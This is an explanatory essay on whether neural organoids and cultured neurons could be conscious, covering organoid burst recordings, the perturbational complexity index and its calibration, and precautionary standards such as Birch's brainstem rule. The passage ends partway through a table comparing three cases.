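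Passing this test would answer Croxford and Bayne's second argument as it applies to that culture, because one part of the tissue would be using activity in another part to deal with something neither part was then receiving signals about. It would add only a little to the case that the culture has experiences, because Croxford and Bayne count laptops and self-driving cars as clearly representational, and a self-driving car can already keep track of a cyclist who passes behind a van.

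## Can electrical recordings reveal experience in a dish?

Electrical recordings can show how neural tissue matures and how its parts affect one another, but nobody can yet tell from them whether the tissue has experiences. The most accurate electrical measure of consciousness, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), separates conscious from unconscious people almost perfectly. Researchers chose its cut-off by testing people who could say whether they had been conscious. Tissue in a dish can't give such reports, so nobody knows which PCI value, if any, would indicate that it has experiences.

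### Organoid bursts and premature babies

Trujillo, Gao and colleagues recorded from human cortical organoids about once a week until the tissue was ten months old (*Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network development*, 2019). They put two or three organoids on each of eight grids of 64 electrodes and recorded for four minutes at a time. They didn't stimulate the tissue for these recordings, so all the activity was spontaneous.

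At two months the organoids were mostly silent, but about every 20 seconds the whole network fired in a short burst. From four months a second peak followed the first by 300 to 500 milliseconds, and by six months the bursts contained a regular rhythm of two or three peaks a second. A drug that blocks inhibitory signals removed this rhythm but left the bursts, so the rhythm depended on inhibition between neurons. Later the bursts became less regular. The team measured this with the coefficient of variation:

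CV = (standard deviation of the gaps between bursts) / (average gap)

The CV is 0 if bursts come at perfectly regular intervals and about 1 if they come at random. It rose from about 0 at two months to about 1 at ten months.

Babies born many weeks early also have brain waves in which bursts alternate with near-silence. Trujillo and colleagues took published data from 39 such infants, aged up to 38 weeks from the mother's last period, and fitted a formula to predict age:

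estimated age = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

The x's are 12 features of a recording, most of which describe the number, length and spacing of the bursts. The w's are weights. The team used software to set them so that the estimates came close to the infants' real ages, then kept the same weights and entered the organoids' features in place of the infants'.

The age estimates were poor for organoids less than 25 weeks old. After that, the average estimate followed the organoids' real age fairly well, though individual estimates varied a lot. The estimates also rose with age in infants whose data the team had held back. They didn't rise significantly in cultures of mouse neurons, monolayers of human neurons, or cultured cells from human fetal brains.

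The match in weeks is weaker evidence than the rise with age. The infants used for training were all between 25 and 38 weeks old, so a formula that always gave "31 weeks" would never be off by more than seven weeks in that range. But it would not produce a rise with age. The rise shows that some features of the bursts change in a similar way in organoids and infants, even though the organoids have no senses or body. This supports the team's view that genes set much of the timetable for early brain activity.

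The team used the software only to estimate age and didn't test whether it could tell an organoid's recordings from a baby's. A formula that estimates children's ages from their heights might also do quite well on apple saplings, so estimating age well doesn't show that an organoid has the brain waves of a baby. Lavazza (2021) writes in *'Consciousnessoids'* that the software found no significant differences between the two, but some features clearly did differ, including the typical length of a burst. He adds that similar patterns don't imply similar subjective states.

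These features are also a poor guide to consciousness. Trujillo and colleagues point out that their formula doesn't work for healthy adults, whose brain waves normally contain no such bursts, yet healthy adults are the people most certain to be conscious. Adults do alternate between bursts and silence under very deep anaesthesia, when they are presumably unconscious. Nobody is sure whether a baby born at 25 weeks has experiences, so even a perfect match with such a baby's brain waves wouldn't settle whether an organoid does.

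### Measuring the response to a pulse

Spontaneous activity can be complex even when the neurons don't influence one another. If everyone in a stadium hummed a different tune, a recording would be complex even though nobody was listening to anyone else. *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* reports that complexity can also rise while a person remains asleep.

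Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, avoided this problem by measuring how the brain responds to a pulse. They started from the idea, central to integrated information theory, that a conscious brain works as a whole and can be in many different states. Their method has five steps.

1. A magnetic coil on the scalp sends a brief pulse into a small area of the cortex. The team repeats this some 150 to 250 times.
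2. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the response. Averaging over the repetitions removes most of the activity that the pulse didn't cause, and software estimates which patches of cortex produced the rest.
3. The software makes a table with a row for each patch and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds. It enters 1 where the patch was significantly active and 0 elsewhere.
4. A compression algorithm counts the distinct patterns in the table.
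5. The software divides this count by the one it would expect from a random series of the same length, with the same proportion of 1s.

A brain can get a low PCI score because its response to a pulse stays local or because many areas respond in much the same way. In one volunteer, a pulse during wakefulness set off a varied series of responses in many areas, and PCI was 0.51. The same pulse during dreamless sleep caused a short response near the coil, and PCI was 0.21. A stronger pulse during sleep reached much of the cortex, but the areas responded so similarly that the table was repetitive, and PCI was only 0.23.

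PCI and the complexity of spontaneous activity do not always change together. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* found that the psychedelic drug psilocybin changed spontaneous complexity but not PCI.

### Counting the patterns

The count in step 4 is called Lempel-Ziv complexity. It comes from the same method that later became the basis of zip files, according to *Effects of External Stimulation on Psychedelic State Neurodynamics*. One version reads a string from left to right and marks off a new piece as soon as it reaches a sequence that doesn't also begin somewhere earlier in the string. Here is a repetitive string of 16 digits:

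0 · 1 · 01010101010101

After the first two digits, everything is a continuation of what came before, so there are only three pieces. A more varied string, also with eight 0s and eight 1s, has seven:

0 · 01 · 10 · 111 · 010 · 0010 · 1

The full index is

PCI = LZ / C, with C = L·H / log₂ L

- LZ is the number of pieces.
- L is the number of entries in the table, or digits in the string.
- H is the entropy of the entries, calculated as for DishBrain's spikes but with p as the proportion of 1s. It runs from 0, when all the entries are the same, to 1, when half are 1s.
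- C is the number of pieces that a random series with the same L and H would have if it were very long.

For both strings, L is 16 and H is 1, so C = 16 / 4 = 4. The normalised figure is 3/4 = 0.75 for the repetitive string and 7/4 = 1.75 for the varied one. Neither makes sense on a scale where a random series should score 1. The formula for C becomes accurate only as the series gets long, so the normalised figure means little for short recordings. In a table of 60 electrodes by 100 moments, L is 6,000 and C is about 478 when H is 1. A series that alternated between 0 and 1 would then score 3/478, or about 0.006, and a random one would score close to 1.

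Dividing by H can also produce a high PCI from just a few chance entries, because H is tiny when a pulse activates very few places. To avoid this, one clinical team sets PCI to zero whenever H is 0.08 or less, which happens when about 1% or fewer of the entries are 1s.

### The values in people

Casali and colleagues tested 32 healthy people and 20 with brain injuries.

| Group | PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy people, awake | 0.44–0.67 |
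| Healthy people in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia | 0.12–0.31 |
| Healthy people, sedated but still rousable | 0.34–0.42 |
| Locked-in patients, aware but able to communicate only with their eyes | 0.51–0.62 |
| Patients who had recovered some communication | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious patients, who sometimes act purposefully | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative patients, who are awake at times but show only reflexes | 0.19–0.31 |

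One sleeper had a PCI of 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking.

The cut-off now in use comes from Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They first tested 150 healthy and brain-injured people who could confirm whether they had been conscious, and a cut-off of 0.31 classified all of them correctly. When they applied it to patients who couldn't communicate, 36 of the 38 minimally conscious patients and 9 of the 43 vegetative patients had values in the conscious range.

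*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients Using the Perturbational Complexity Index* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) used the same cut-off on new patients in Moscow. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above it, as did 4 of 11 unresponsive patients. Six months later, one of those four had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the team did not know how the fourth was doing.

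Ketamine provides the best evidence that PCI reflects experience and not just responsiveness. Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, reanalysed recordings from 15 volunteers, five for each of three anaesthetics. All three drugs made the volunteers unresponsive. Those given propofol or xenon had low PCI and remembered no experience, while those given ketamine reported dreams and their PCI stayed above 0.31.

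Even in patients, though, researchers can't fully check the index. They know that it misses few people who show signs of consciousness, but not how often it gives a false alarm in vegetative patients, because they have no other way to find out which of those patients are conscious.

### Pulses in a dish of rat neurons

PCI looks well suited to neurons in a dish because it requires no sense organs, movement or cooperation. A multielectrode array can deliver the pulse and record the response. Its electrodes touch the tissue, so researchers don't need to estimate where a signal came from.

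Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, tried this with neurons from the cortex of rat embryos. Like cloned human neurons in a dish, these formed a flat, randomly connected layer. The team ran nine experiments on cultures five to seven weeks old. They recorded spontaneous activity for half an hour, then delivered 120 electrical pulses at each of two places, one every five seconds. They then added carbachol, which mimics acetylcholine, a chemical that helps keep the brain awake, and repeated the pulses an hour later.

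Before receiving carbachol, the cultures fired in synchronised bursts with slow waves, somewhat like a sleeping cortex. The drug weakened the slow waves and broke up the bursts. The complexity of spontaneous activity rose by about 130%, although the rise was statistically significant in only six of the nine experiments. By this measure, the cultures seemed to have moved from a sleep-like state to a more wake-like one.

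PCI changed much less.

| Tissue | Comparison | Rise in PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Dreamless sleep to waking | about 100% |
| Brain slices | Before and after activating drugs | about 80% |
| Rat cultures | Before and after carbachol | 22%, or 11% without one experiment |

Colombi and colleagues suspected that one experiment was an outlier. In it, carbachol had greatly reduced the number of places that responded to the pulse, which lowered H. Dividing by a smaller H raised PCI even though the response looked no more complex. Without this experiment, the rise was no longer significant. Dropping data after seeing the result is always a bit risky, but here the formula provides a reason to do so. The team also calculated PCI from the slower electrical waves instead of the spikes and found almost no change, from 0.207 to 0.214.

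Colombi and colleagues conclude that the drug made individual neurons fire more independently, which made the noise more complex, but that the network lacked the structure to turn a pulse into a long and varied response. This suggests that the chemistry of a waking brain isn't enough to make a flat layer of neurons, like these cultures or DishBrain, respond as a waking brain does. But there were only nine experiments, and the drug always came after the baseline. Measuring how much PCI drifts without the drug would have required cultures that received plain fluid at the same point.

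### Measurements in organoids since 2024

Organoids have more structure than a flat layer, so they might give more complex responses. No one seems to have published a PCI for a human organoid, but several teams have made related measurements.

*Complex activity and short-term plasticity of human cerebral organoids reciprocally connected with axons* (2024) compared single organoids, fused organoids, and pairs linked by a bundle of nerve fibres. The linked pairs had the most complex activity. Within about seven weeks they produced strong waves of 0.5 to 4 cycles a second, which single organoids in earlier work had taken months to develop. The main comparisons used only three to five organoids, but the result fits Colombi and colleagues' suspicion that the layout of connections matters.

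It also fits Breyton and colleagues' computer model of 84 connected brain regions. With weak connections, the regions acted independently and a pulse had little effect, while strong connections made them settle into a fixed pattern. A pulse set off a complex response only at an intermediate connection strength. If tissue works the same way, adding more and more connections to an assembloid could first raise its PCI and then lower it.

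Ferraz, Muotri and Kihara (2025), in *Deciphering Complexity in Human Brain Organoids via a Novel Hurst Exponent Estimation*, looked for a better measure of complexity in spontaneous firing. The Hurst exponent describes how long a signal's past continues to influence it. At 0.5 the past has no lasting influence, and above 0.5 a busy spell tends to be followed by more activity. The researchers found that variation in the exponent was a better guide to an organoid's growing complexity than the exponent itself. That variation may help researchers compare older and younger organoids, but nobody has tested it as a measure of consciousness.

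Two studies of stimulation suggest practical problems with using the perturbational complexity index (PCI) on organoids. In healthy people, PCI did not vary significantly with the location or strength of the pulse, as long as the pulse produced a response. But according to *Electrical stimulation elicits space- and parameter-dependent spiking responses in human cortical organoids*, the spikes that follow a pulse in an organoid depend on both the location and the settings. A laboratory could therefore get different PCI values from the same organoid by moving the electrode. *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) reports that responses weaken under repeated stimulation. PCI averages the responses to a hundred or more pulses, so if later responses are weaker, the average may not describe any single response well.

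### Why the human cut-off doesn't carry over

Colombi and colleagues warn against comparing PCI values from neurons in a dish with those from humans. In one of their experiments, carbachol raised the PCI of a dish of rat neurons from 0.22 to 0.35. The human cut-off of 0.31 would classify the dish as unconscious before carbachol and conscious after it.

Part of the trouble is technical, because the figure of 0.31 applies to one particular way of recording from a human head. An electrode on the scalp picks up the combined activity of a very large number of neurons, while an electrode on a chip picks up a few nearby ones. The value also depends on the number of recording sites, the time resolution, and the length of the period analyzed. Casali's team used 300 milliseconds after the pulse, and Colombi's used 500. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* notes that researchers often use a separate name,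 intracranial multi-unit PCI, when they calculate the index from spikes in animals.

Even with a standardised method, we wouldn't know whether a high PCI in a dish was evidence of experience. Like learning Pong, it is evidence only if it is more likely with experience than without it. Casarotto and colleagues could estimate both probabilities for people. In their group of 150, everyone who had been conscious scored above the cut-off, and everyone who had been unconscious scored at or below it. For tissue in a dish, no group is known to have or lack experience, so both probabilities are unknown.

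There is some reason to think that, outside a brain, a system with no experience could easily have a high PCI. Imagine a row of 60 lamps controlled by a computer, all off. At each step, a lamp looks at the previous step and comes on if exactly one of these was true:

- the lamp to its left was on
- the lamp itself, or the one to its right, was on.

While all the lamps are off, nothing happens. Switching on a single lamp starts a pattern that spreads along the row. This is Rule 30, and its output is so irregular that programmers have used it to generate random numbers. Because the pattern spreads widely and is hard to compress, a table of the 60 lamps over 100 steps would almost certainly have a PCI far above 0.31, though few people would think the lamps had experiences.

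*Beyond mimicry* proposes extending PCI to organoids and computers. It treats complexity that is organised, grows with the difficulty of a task and predicts how well the system handles new cases as "clear evidence of consciousness-related processing". The extra conditions would exclude the lamps, which do no task. But these conditions test competence, so a program could meet them, and no one has shown that competent programs have experiences. As with the theories of consciousness, evidence from whole brains doesn't show that the same feature would be enough for experience in a chip or an organoid.

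A low PCI in tissue is hard to interpret too. An organoid a few millimetres across might produce simple responses just because it is small. And if a theory that ties experience to the midbrain is right, the complexity of responses in cortical tissue may not indicate whether the tissue has experiences.

PCI also doesn't measure valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, so even a perfectly calibrated index would show whether tissue was conscious but not whether it was suffering.

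### Finding fixed points for tissue

In people, PCI is calibrated against states such as waking, dreaming and dreamless sleep, much as a thermometer is calibrated against melting ice and boiling water. Without such fixed points, a thermometer can show that one thing is warmer than another but can't give temperatures. Researchers can look for substitutes for these states in tissue.

A first test could use anaesthetics. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation in Rats* reports that PCI drops sharply in rats under general anaesthesia, much as it does in people. It also offers evidence of a possible cause, a brief pause in neuronal firing after the pulse that cuts the response short. A laboratory could give organoids propofol, xenon or ketamine at doses that reduce their overall firing equally. If the organoids worked like human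 brains, PCI would fall with propofol and xenon but not with ketamine.

That result would show that complex responses in the tissue depend on some of the same mechanisms as in a brain, but not that the tissue had lost an experience, because anaesthetics act on neurons whether or not they belong to anything conscious. A negative result would be easier to interpret. If PCI stayed the same under all three drugs, or fell equally with each, it would probably be measuring something different in organoids than in people.

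**Sleep-like and wake-like states** could be compared within the same organoid. The John Templeton Foundation is funding a project to establish both states in cortical organoids, record their electrical activity and energy use, and then use the two states to test theories of consciousness. But tissue can show wake-like activity without being awake. In brain slices, activating drugs raise PCI by about 80%, nearly as much as waking does in people, yet neuroscientists don't usually think the slices wake up. To make the comparison informative, the project would need a sign of waking in organoids that is independent of the electrical patterns being tested.

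A team might learn more by recording from a series of related systems, namely people, rats, brain slices, cell cultures and organoids. They could use electrodes that sample the tissue in the same way, or reduce every recording to the same number of sites and time points. They would choose a cut-off that separates awake rats from anaesthetised ones, then apply it unchanged to mice, ferrets and people. If the same cut-off worked in brains of very different sizes, it would be less likely to depend on something peculiar to the human head. If it instead shifted steadily with brain size, the team could at least estimate it for a brain of a million neurons. Applying that estimate to an organoid would still go beyond the evidence, because all the animals tested would have complete brains in living bodies.

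Recordings from fetuses and newborns could fill part of the gap between adults and organoids. Lavazza mentions a study that used magnetic recordings to measure the entropy and compressibility of brain activity shortly before and after birth. Such recordings could show whether an organoid responds like a developing brain of similar age. They can't set a cut-off for experience, because a fetus can't report its experiences either.

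It should be easier to calibrate the low end of the scale. Laboratories can grow tissue resembling the spinal cord and keep slices of cerebellum alive. The evidence that these parts of the nervous system don't produce experience is much stronger than any evidence that a cortical organoid does. A team could choose its cut-off and analysis in advance, then analyze recordings from this tissue and from cortical organoids without knowing which were which. If the spinal tissue's responses were as complex as those of an awake rat's cortex, a high value in a cortical organoid would be almost no evidence that the organoid was conscious.

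## How much evidence should count as a realistic possibility of sentience?

Nobody can yet test whether grown neural tissue feels anything, so laboratories have to decide how much evidence should make them careful. Birch's answer, probably the most workable so far, is to start considering precautions once at least one credible theory, backed by evidence, implies that the tissue could be sentient. By that standard, neither the neurons that play games nor the Stanford pain-pathway assembloid qualifies, but an assembloid with a working brainstem would, although it is hard to say what counts as "working".

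### Where to set the bar

Takuya Niikawa and colleagues require the least evidence. In 2022 they proposed that researchers should assume, as a precaution, that current neural organoids are conscious. Croxford and Bayne describe this assumption as provisional and say it credits organoids with a range of experiences. Discover Magazine's *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma* presents it as a way to bypass the question of whether anyone could prove that an organoid has an inner life.

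If the only reason for the assumption is that nobody can rule consciousness out, the same reasoning applies to far too many things. "It is possible that organoids are conscious" can mean that there is some evidence for it, or just that nothing excludes it. Croxford and Bayne point out that, on some accounts of consciousness, plants, large language models and even expander graphs (a type of well-connected mathematical network) could be conscious. Niikawa and colleagues could reply that organoids, unlike plants, contain human neurons. That argument rests on resemblance to a brain, so they would need to say how much resemblance is enough.

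In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Koplin and Savulescu propose treating an organoid as possibly conscious once it resembles the brain of a fetus at 20 weeks. This leaves a margin for error, since some estimates put the start of consciousness at about 25 weeks and of pain at about 30. The threshold is hard to apply because organoids don't mature evenly. Wood and colleagues point out that some have electrical activity much like that of premature babies, who are past 20 weeks, yet no organoid has the overall layout of a fetal brain at any age. Koplin and Savulescu mean resemblance in structure, and they accept that the comparison is coarse.

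Croxford and Bayne set a higher bar, which they call reasonable suspicion. Consciousness has to be a live possibility "given assumptions that command broad assent" among experts. They think newborn babies, some people with severe brain damage and many animals meet this standard, but that isolated organoids don't, because they have never had a body and probably don't represent anything.

Birch's standard lies between these. A system is a sentience candidate if the available evidence

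- implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore when making policy, and
- is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions.

He considers it reckless or negligent to make decisions that could cause a sentience candidate to suffer without asking which precautions would be proportionate. The answer might be a ban, a small change to an experiment, or no precautions.

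Birch's standard differs from Croxford and Bayne's mainly in how much agreement it requires. For Birch, support from one reasonable theory is enough. Croxford and Bayne reply that no theory has wide support, so an appeal to theory can't create a well-grounded suspicion. This matters less for animals, because scientists who disagree about theories can still agree that a wounded animal's behaviour is a sign of pain. Croxford and Bayne allow that science might one day find neural properties that are enough for consciousness. Until then, isolated tissue, which has no behaviour, could hardly meet their standard even if it were suffering, and that seems a good reason to prefer Birch's.

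Some bioethicists would reserve strong precautions for tissue that shows a warning sign, such as integrated circuits between thalamus and cortex, and that more than one theory predicts to be conscious. This would prevent a single mistaken theory from restricting research. But the midbrain and cortex theories disagree about which tissue matters, so an assembloid could meet all of one group of theorists' criteria and still not receive strong precautions because the other group was unconvinced. Another proposed sign, perturbational complexity above the accepted threshold, can't be used yet because no such threshold exists for tissue.

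The proposals also set thresholds for different things. Those from Niikawa's group and from Croxford and Bayne concern consciousness, while Birch's concerns sentience. Kreitmair argues in *Consciousness and the ethics of human brain organoid research* that what people can find out about an organoid's consciousness isn't enough to determine which protections it should have. For example, if an organoid had only neutral experiences, giving it an anaesthetic wouldn't prevent any suffering.

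### The five views Birch takes seriously

To decide which theories are reasonable, Birch sorts views about the neural basis of sentience into five groups, from least to most inclusive.

| View | What sentience depends on | Animals that could be sentient |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mechanisms found only in primates, such as those in part of the prefrontal cortex | Primates |
| R2 | Mechanisms special to the neocortex | Mammals |
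| R3 | The neocortex in mammals, or another structure that does a similar job, such as the pallium in birds | Mammals, birds and perhaps others |
| R4 | Circuits beneath the cortex, centred on the midbrain | Vertebrates |
| R5 | The same circuits, or another structure that does a similar job, such as the central complex in insects | Vertebrates, insects and perhaps other invertebrates |

Global workspace theory, recurrent processing theory and Hakwan Lau's higher-order theory fit best under R3. The midbrain theorists Merker, Panksepp and Solms could accept either R4 or R5.

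Birch excludes some restrictive views of sentience and some permissive ones. He thinks sentience can't require language, because people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards what they experienced during that time. He also excludes theories on which a spinal cord could feel by itself, and the strong form of integrated information theory. He thinks all these views have too little evidence to guide serious practical decisions, though he doesn't claim to have refuted them.

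He calls agreement on this range a "meta-consensus". Scientists can disagree about which view is true and still agree on which ones deserve serious consideration. This is a proposal, not the result of a poll, and supporters of strong integrated information theory would presumably reject it. Still, people can use evidence to argue for adding a specific view to the range, which is harder to do for general unease about brains in dishes.

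Applying the list to tissue is harder than applying it to animals, because animals have complete brains. Some R2 theorists suspect that the large pyramidal neurons in the fifth layer of the neocortex have special properties that support consciousness. This explains why a mouse might be sentient and a fish might not, but it leaves open whether a few million cortical neurons would be enough without the rest of the animal. Birch addresses this question with an argument from brain death.

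### What brain death implies about organoids

Doctors may legally remove organs from registered donors who are brain-dead. Birch explains that, in practice, they test whether the brainstem has permanently stopped functioning, not whether every brain cell has died. Theorists holding any of the five views, R1 to R5, can accept that such a patient is no longer sentient. Midbrain theorists can accept it because the midbrain is the top of the brainstem, and those who focus on the cortex can accept it because the human cortex can't sustain coordinated activity without a brainstem. Current organoids don't have a working brainstem either, so all five views give good reason to doubt that they are sentient.

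The argument works well as a test of consistency. Someone who worries that a cortical organoid is suffering has to explain why they don't worry about an organ donor, whose brain may also contain living cells.

Patients whose brainstem has stopped working provide less conclusive evidence of what healthy cortex would do alone, because the injury has usually damaged much of their cortex too. Children who have had one hemisphere surgically disconnected are a better test, and the sleep-like slow waves in their isolated cortex support Birch's conclusion. But their brains developed relying on a brainstem, and tissue that grew without one might have some other source of sustained activity.

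### The brainstem rule

Birch proposes that a neural organoid is a sentience candidate if it develops or connects to a functioning brainstem that regulates arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles. If losing the brainstem ends sentience in a person, having one might make sentience possible in an organoid. The brainstem has to include the midbrain. An artificial substitute that did the same job would also count, and the organoid's size does not matter.

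If an organoid meets the rule, confidence that it feels nothing is no longer justified. It still might not be sentient, because the midbrain theories may be false. Birch also allows that an organoid could qualify as a sentience candidate in other ways, so failing the rule wouldn't show that it was safe to ignore.

An organoid could acquire a brainstem by growing one or by connecting to a living one. It might grow one much as organoids in a 2021 experiment spontaneously grew optic vesicles, the structures that develop into eyes. As for connecting to one, organoids placed near a mouse's spinal cord in a 2019 experiment grew nerve fibres into it and made the attached muscle contract, and Birch imagines a later version that uses a living mouse brainstem. He regards children born with almost no cortex as sentience candidates because their midbrains still work. If he is right, it would be inconsistent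 to dismiss an organoid with the same working parts just because it isn't a whole organism.

The provision for artificial substitutes needs to be stricter. Colombi and colleagues broke up the sleep-like bursts in flat cultures of rat neurons by giving them a drug that mimics a chemical the waking brain releases. A pump on a timer could give an organoid such a drug every morning and wash it out every night. The organoid would then have a daily cycle, and it might be a candidate on a literal reading of the rule.

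A midbrain theorist would not be persuaded by the pump, because it contains none of the circuits that are supposed to produce feeling. Theorists who focus on the cortex would find it harder to dismiss. They compare the brainstem to a power cable, and they dismissed organoids partly because organoids lack this power, which the pump might supply. They could still object that the organoid has no workspace, or no stages of perception. The John Templeton Foundation's project on sleep-like and wake-like organoids may soon make it a practical question whether a device can substitute for a brainstem. One sensible rule would be to count a substitute only if it responds to the state of the tissue, as a brainstem does, and not just to a clock.

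### Does the rule misread Merker?

In a 2021 paper, Birch and Heather Browning argued for caution about midbrain organoids. Croxford and Bayne think the paper misreads Merker as identifying consciousness with midbrain activity. On their reading, the midbrain matters to Merker only because it combines information about the body and the surroundings in a single model, and an isolated organoid has neither kind of information. Their objection also applies to the brainstem rule.

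The objection fits Merker's emphasis on a model that guides action, and it shows a weakness in the brainstem rule. A sleep-wake cycle shows that something regulates arousal, but not that anything models a body or a world. Patients in a vegetative state have sleep-wake cycles but show only reflexes, and many of them may have no experiences.

But the rule doesn't depend on Merker alone. Panksepp's work on animals suggests that directly stimulating a fear circuit is enough to cause fear. If so, the circuit can cause fear without accurate information about a threat. Birch makes a similar point with phantom pain, in which the brain's pain mechanisms are active without any physical stimulus. He worries that an organoid could develop versions of the pathways for pain, thirst or cold, and that its environment could then activate them unpredictably.

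Croxford and Bayne could answer that those animals, and most people with phantom pain, had ordinary bodies while their brains were developing. The dispute would then be about whether a brain must once have had a body to be sentient. Their case that it must is reasonable but far from certain, and a system needs only a realistic possibility of sentience to count as a sentience candidate. The objection also doesn't apply to an organoid connected to a mouse's brainstem, because that brainstem once regulated a mouse's body.

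Birch adds that nobody could be confident that sentience would end if a person lost their body but kept a fully functional brainstem. He thinks an organoid with a working brainstem would be a similar system, built up from cells instead of stripped down from a person. That inference is hasty, because tissue built this way might never acquire the connections that form through life in a body. The best response to Croxford and Bayne may be to scale precautions to the evidence. Sleep-wake cycles would be enough to start a review, and evidence that the midbrain tissue was combining signals about needs and surroundings would justify much stricter protection.

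### What scientific bodies and organoid researchers think

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes guidelines that sort research by how much ethical review it needs. Its *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) states that there is currently no biological evidence of "issues of concern, such as consciousness or pain perception" that would warrant specialised review of neural organoids. The guidelines therefore exempt them from that review, along with routine cell cultures, but advise researchers to be aware of ethical issues that may arise as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories join several together. The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation?* mentions this advice alongside the concern that models of pain circuits might acquire properties related to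 sensation. The ISSCR's 2025 revision of its guidelines was about embryo models.

The ISSCR's wording is accurate but less reassuring than it sounds, because without a validated measure of consciousness in tissue, a lack of evidence for consciousness is only weak evidence against it. The guidelines also don't specify when awareness of the issue should lead to review. For embryo models, by contrast, the ISSCR requires researchers to propose a time limit and rules out open-ended growth. Researchers have kept neural organoids alive for five years.

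The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026), written by a British working group chaired by Jackson, came closer to naming such a point. It concluded that present models lack the biological complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience, and that new legislation would be premature. But it also recommended a shared framework for recognising sentience candidates, which could trigger mandatory extra review. The factors it lists include greater biological complexity, a connection to a computer that lets the tissue interact with its environment, and research that aims to replicate pain responses.

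Organoid researchers seem mostly unworried. Wood and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Lavazza and a co-author, who concluded that the scientific community does not yet consider the possibility of consciousness "pertinent". Wood and colleagues also note that the German National Academy of Sciences doesn't expect organoids to become conscious in the foreseeable future. The Embassy of Good Science's *Human organoids in research as scientific potential and ethical challenges* describes interviews in which scientists had clear opinions about consciousness and moral status, and some raised other ethical problems, such as donors' consent.

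These researchers know better than anyone what their tissue contains, so their views are good evidence that it lacks a working brainstem or a mature cortex. But growing organoids doesn't make someone an expert on whether tissue needs those things to be conscious. Researchers also have an interest in avoiding new restrictions. And sentience may not seem pertinent to them because they think it is unlikely, or because it doesn't affect their current experiments.

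According to The Scientist's *Human neural organoid research needs better regulation*, Green Neuroscience Laboratory warned at a 2019 conference that organoids might feel pain. Jackson reports that some neuroscientists at the same meeting called for a moratorium until there was a way to screen for consciousness. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, told The Scientist that most scientists think pain is unlikely because organoids are too small and incomplete. Incompleteness is the better reason, since bees are sentience candidates with about one million neurons, and the largest organoids Greely mentions have one or two million.

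No one is currently responsible for noticing when the tissue crosses a threshold. The summary of Stanford's *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026) points out that university boards review one protocol at a time and that no international body monitors the field.

### The cost of being wrong

The bioethicist Tomasz Żuradzki, whom Jackson discusses, distinguishes two mistakes. Society could allow harmful research on tissue that turns out to matter morally, or forbid research on tissue that doesn't. He argues that anyone who invokes precaution assumes the first mistake is worse, and that this assumption needs its own defence. Jackson replies that the criticism applies mainly to strong precaution, which tries to eliminate the risk, and less to a more moderate version that would only try to reduce possible suffering.

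Forbidding useful research could harm patients. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes how researchers used assembloids to study Timothy syndrome, a serious genetic disorder that affects the heart and brain. They watched neurons migrate abnormally, which nobody could have done in a fetus. They identified possible causes and tested a drug that restored normal migration. The drug is now being tested for safety in animals before clinical trials.

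If researchers wrongly assumed that an organoid was not sentient, the mistake would be hard to discover. A technician may notice that a mouse in pain has stopped eating, but an organoid has no way to show distress. Laboratories can also make many copies of the same tissue and keep them for years, so one wrong assumption could affect many subjects.

A simple calculation shows why the two mistakes don't lead to one threshold for everything. Let p be the probability that the tissue is sentient, H the harm that a precaution would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the precaution. Then the precaution is worth taking when

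p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose H is 1,000 on some common scale. Giving the tissue an anaesthetic before an experiment might impose a burden of 1, and would be worthwhile if p was above 0.1%. A ban that imposed a burden of 300 would be worthwhile only if p was above 30%. So minor precautions make sense on much weaker evidence than bans do.

Birch doubts that people can agree on a value for p, and expects ethics boards to weigh the risks in broad terms. He restricts the list of theories first because, under the formula, even a theory with almost no evidence could justify a ban if H is large enough, and there are endless theories like that, with conflicting implications.

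C should include the loss of alternatives to animal research. Suppose a project could use either 200 organoids, each with a 1% chance of being sentient, or 40 mice, which are almost certainly sentient. The expected number of sentient subjects is 2 with the organoids and about 40 with the mice. If each sentient subject would suffer equally, a ban on the organoids that led the laboratory to use mice instead would increase expected suffering unless p, the chance that each organoid is sentient, was above 40/200, or 20%. This is why Birch opposes favouring research on animals that are clearly sentient over research on tissue that only might be.

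The comparison only works if the organoids replace the mice. Birch notes that animal research has grown drastically during the fifty years in which scientists have officially aimed to replace and reduce it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says organoids could increase demand for animals, because some experiments involve transplanting organoids into them.

More research could reduce the uncertainty, but finding out which tissue can suffer may involve creating some that can. McKeown (2023) describes this dilemma in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*. But Jackson points out that if ignorance were a good enough reason to treat organoids as non-sentient, researchers would have an incentive to stay ignorant. The same worry applies to the second condition in Birch's definition, which can rule tissue out as a candidate because nobody has studied it well enough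 to identify what might harm it.

### Three cases

The standards give different answers about whether to take precautions with particular systems.

| Standard | Neuron chip playing a game | Pain-pathway assembloid | Assembloid with a working midbrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niikawa and colleagues | Yes, if their reasoning extends to flat cultures | Yes | Yes |
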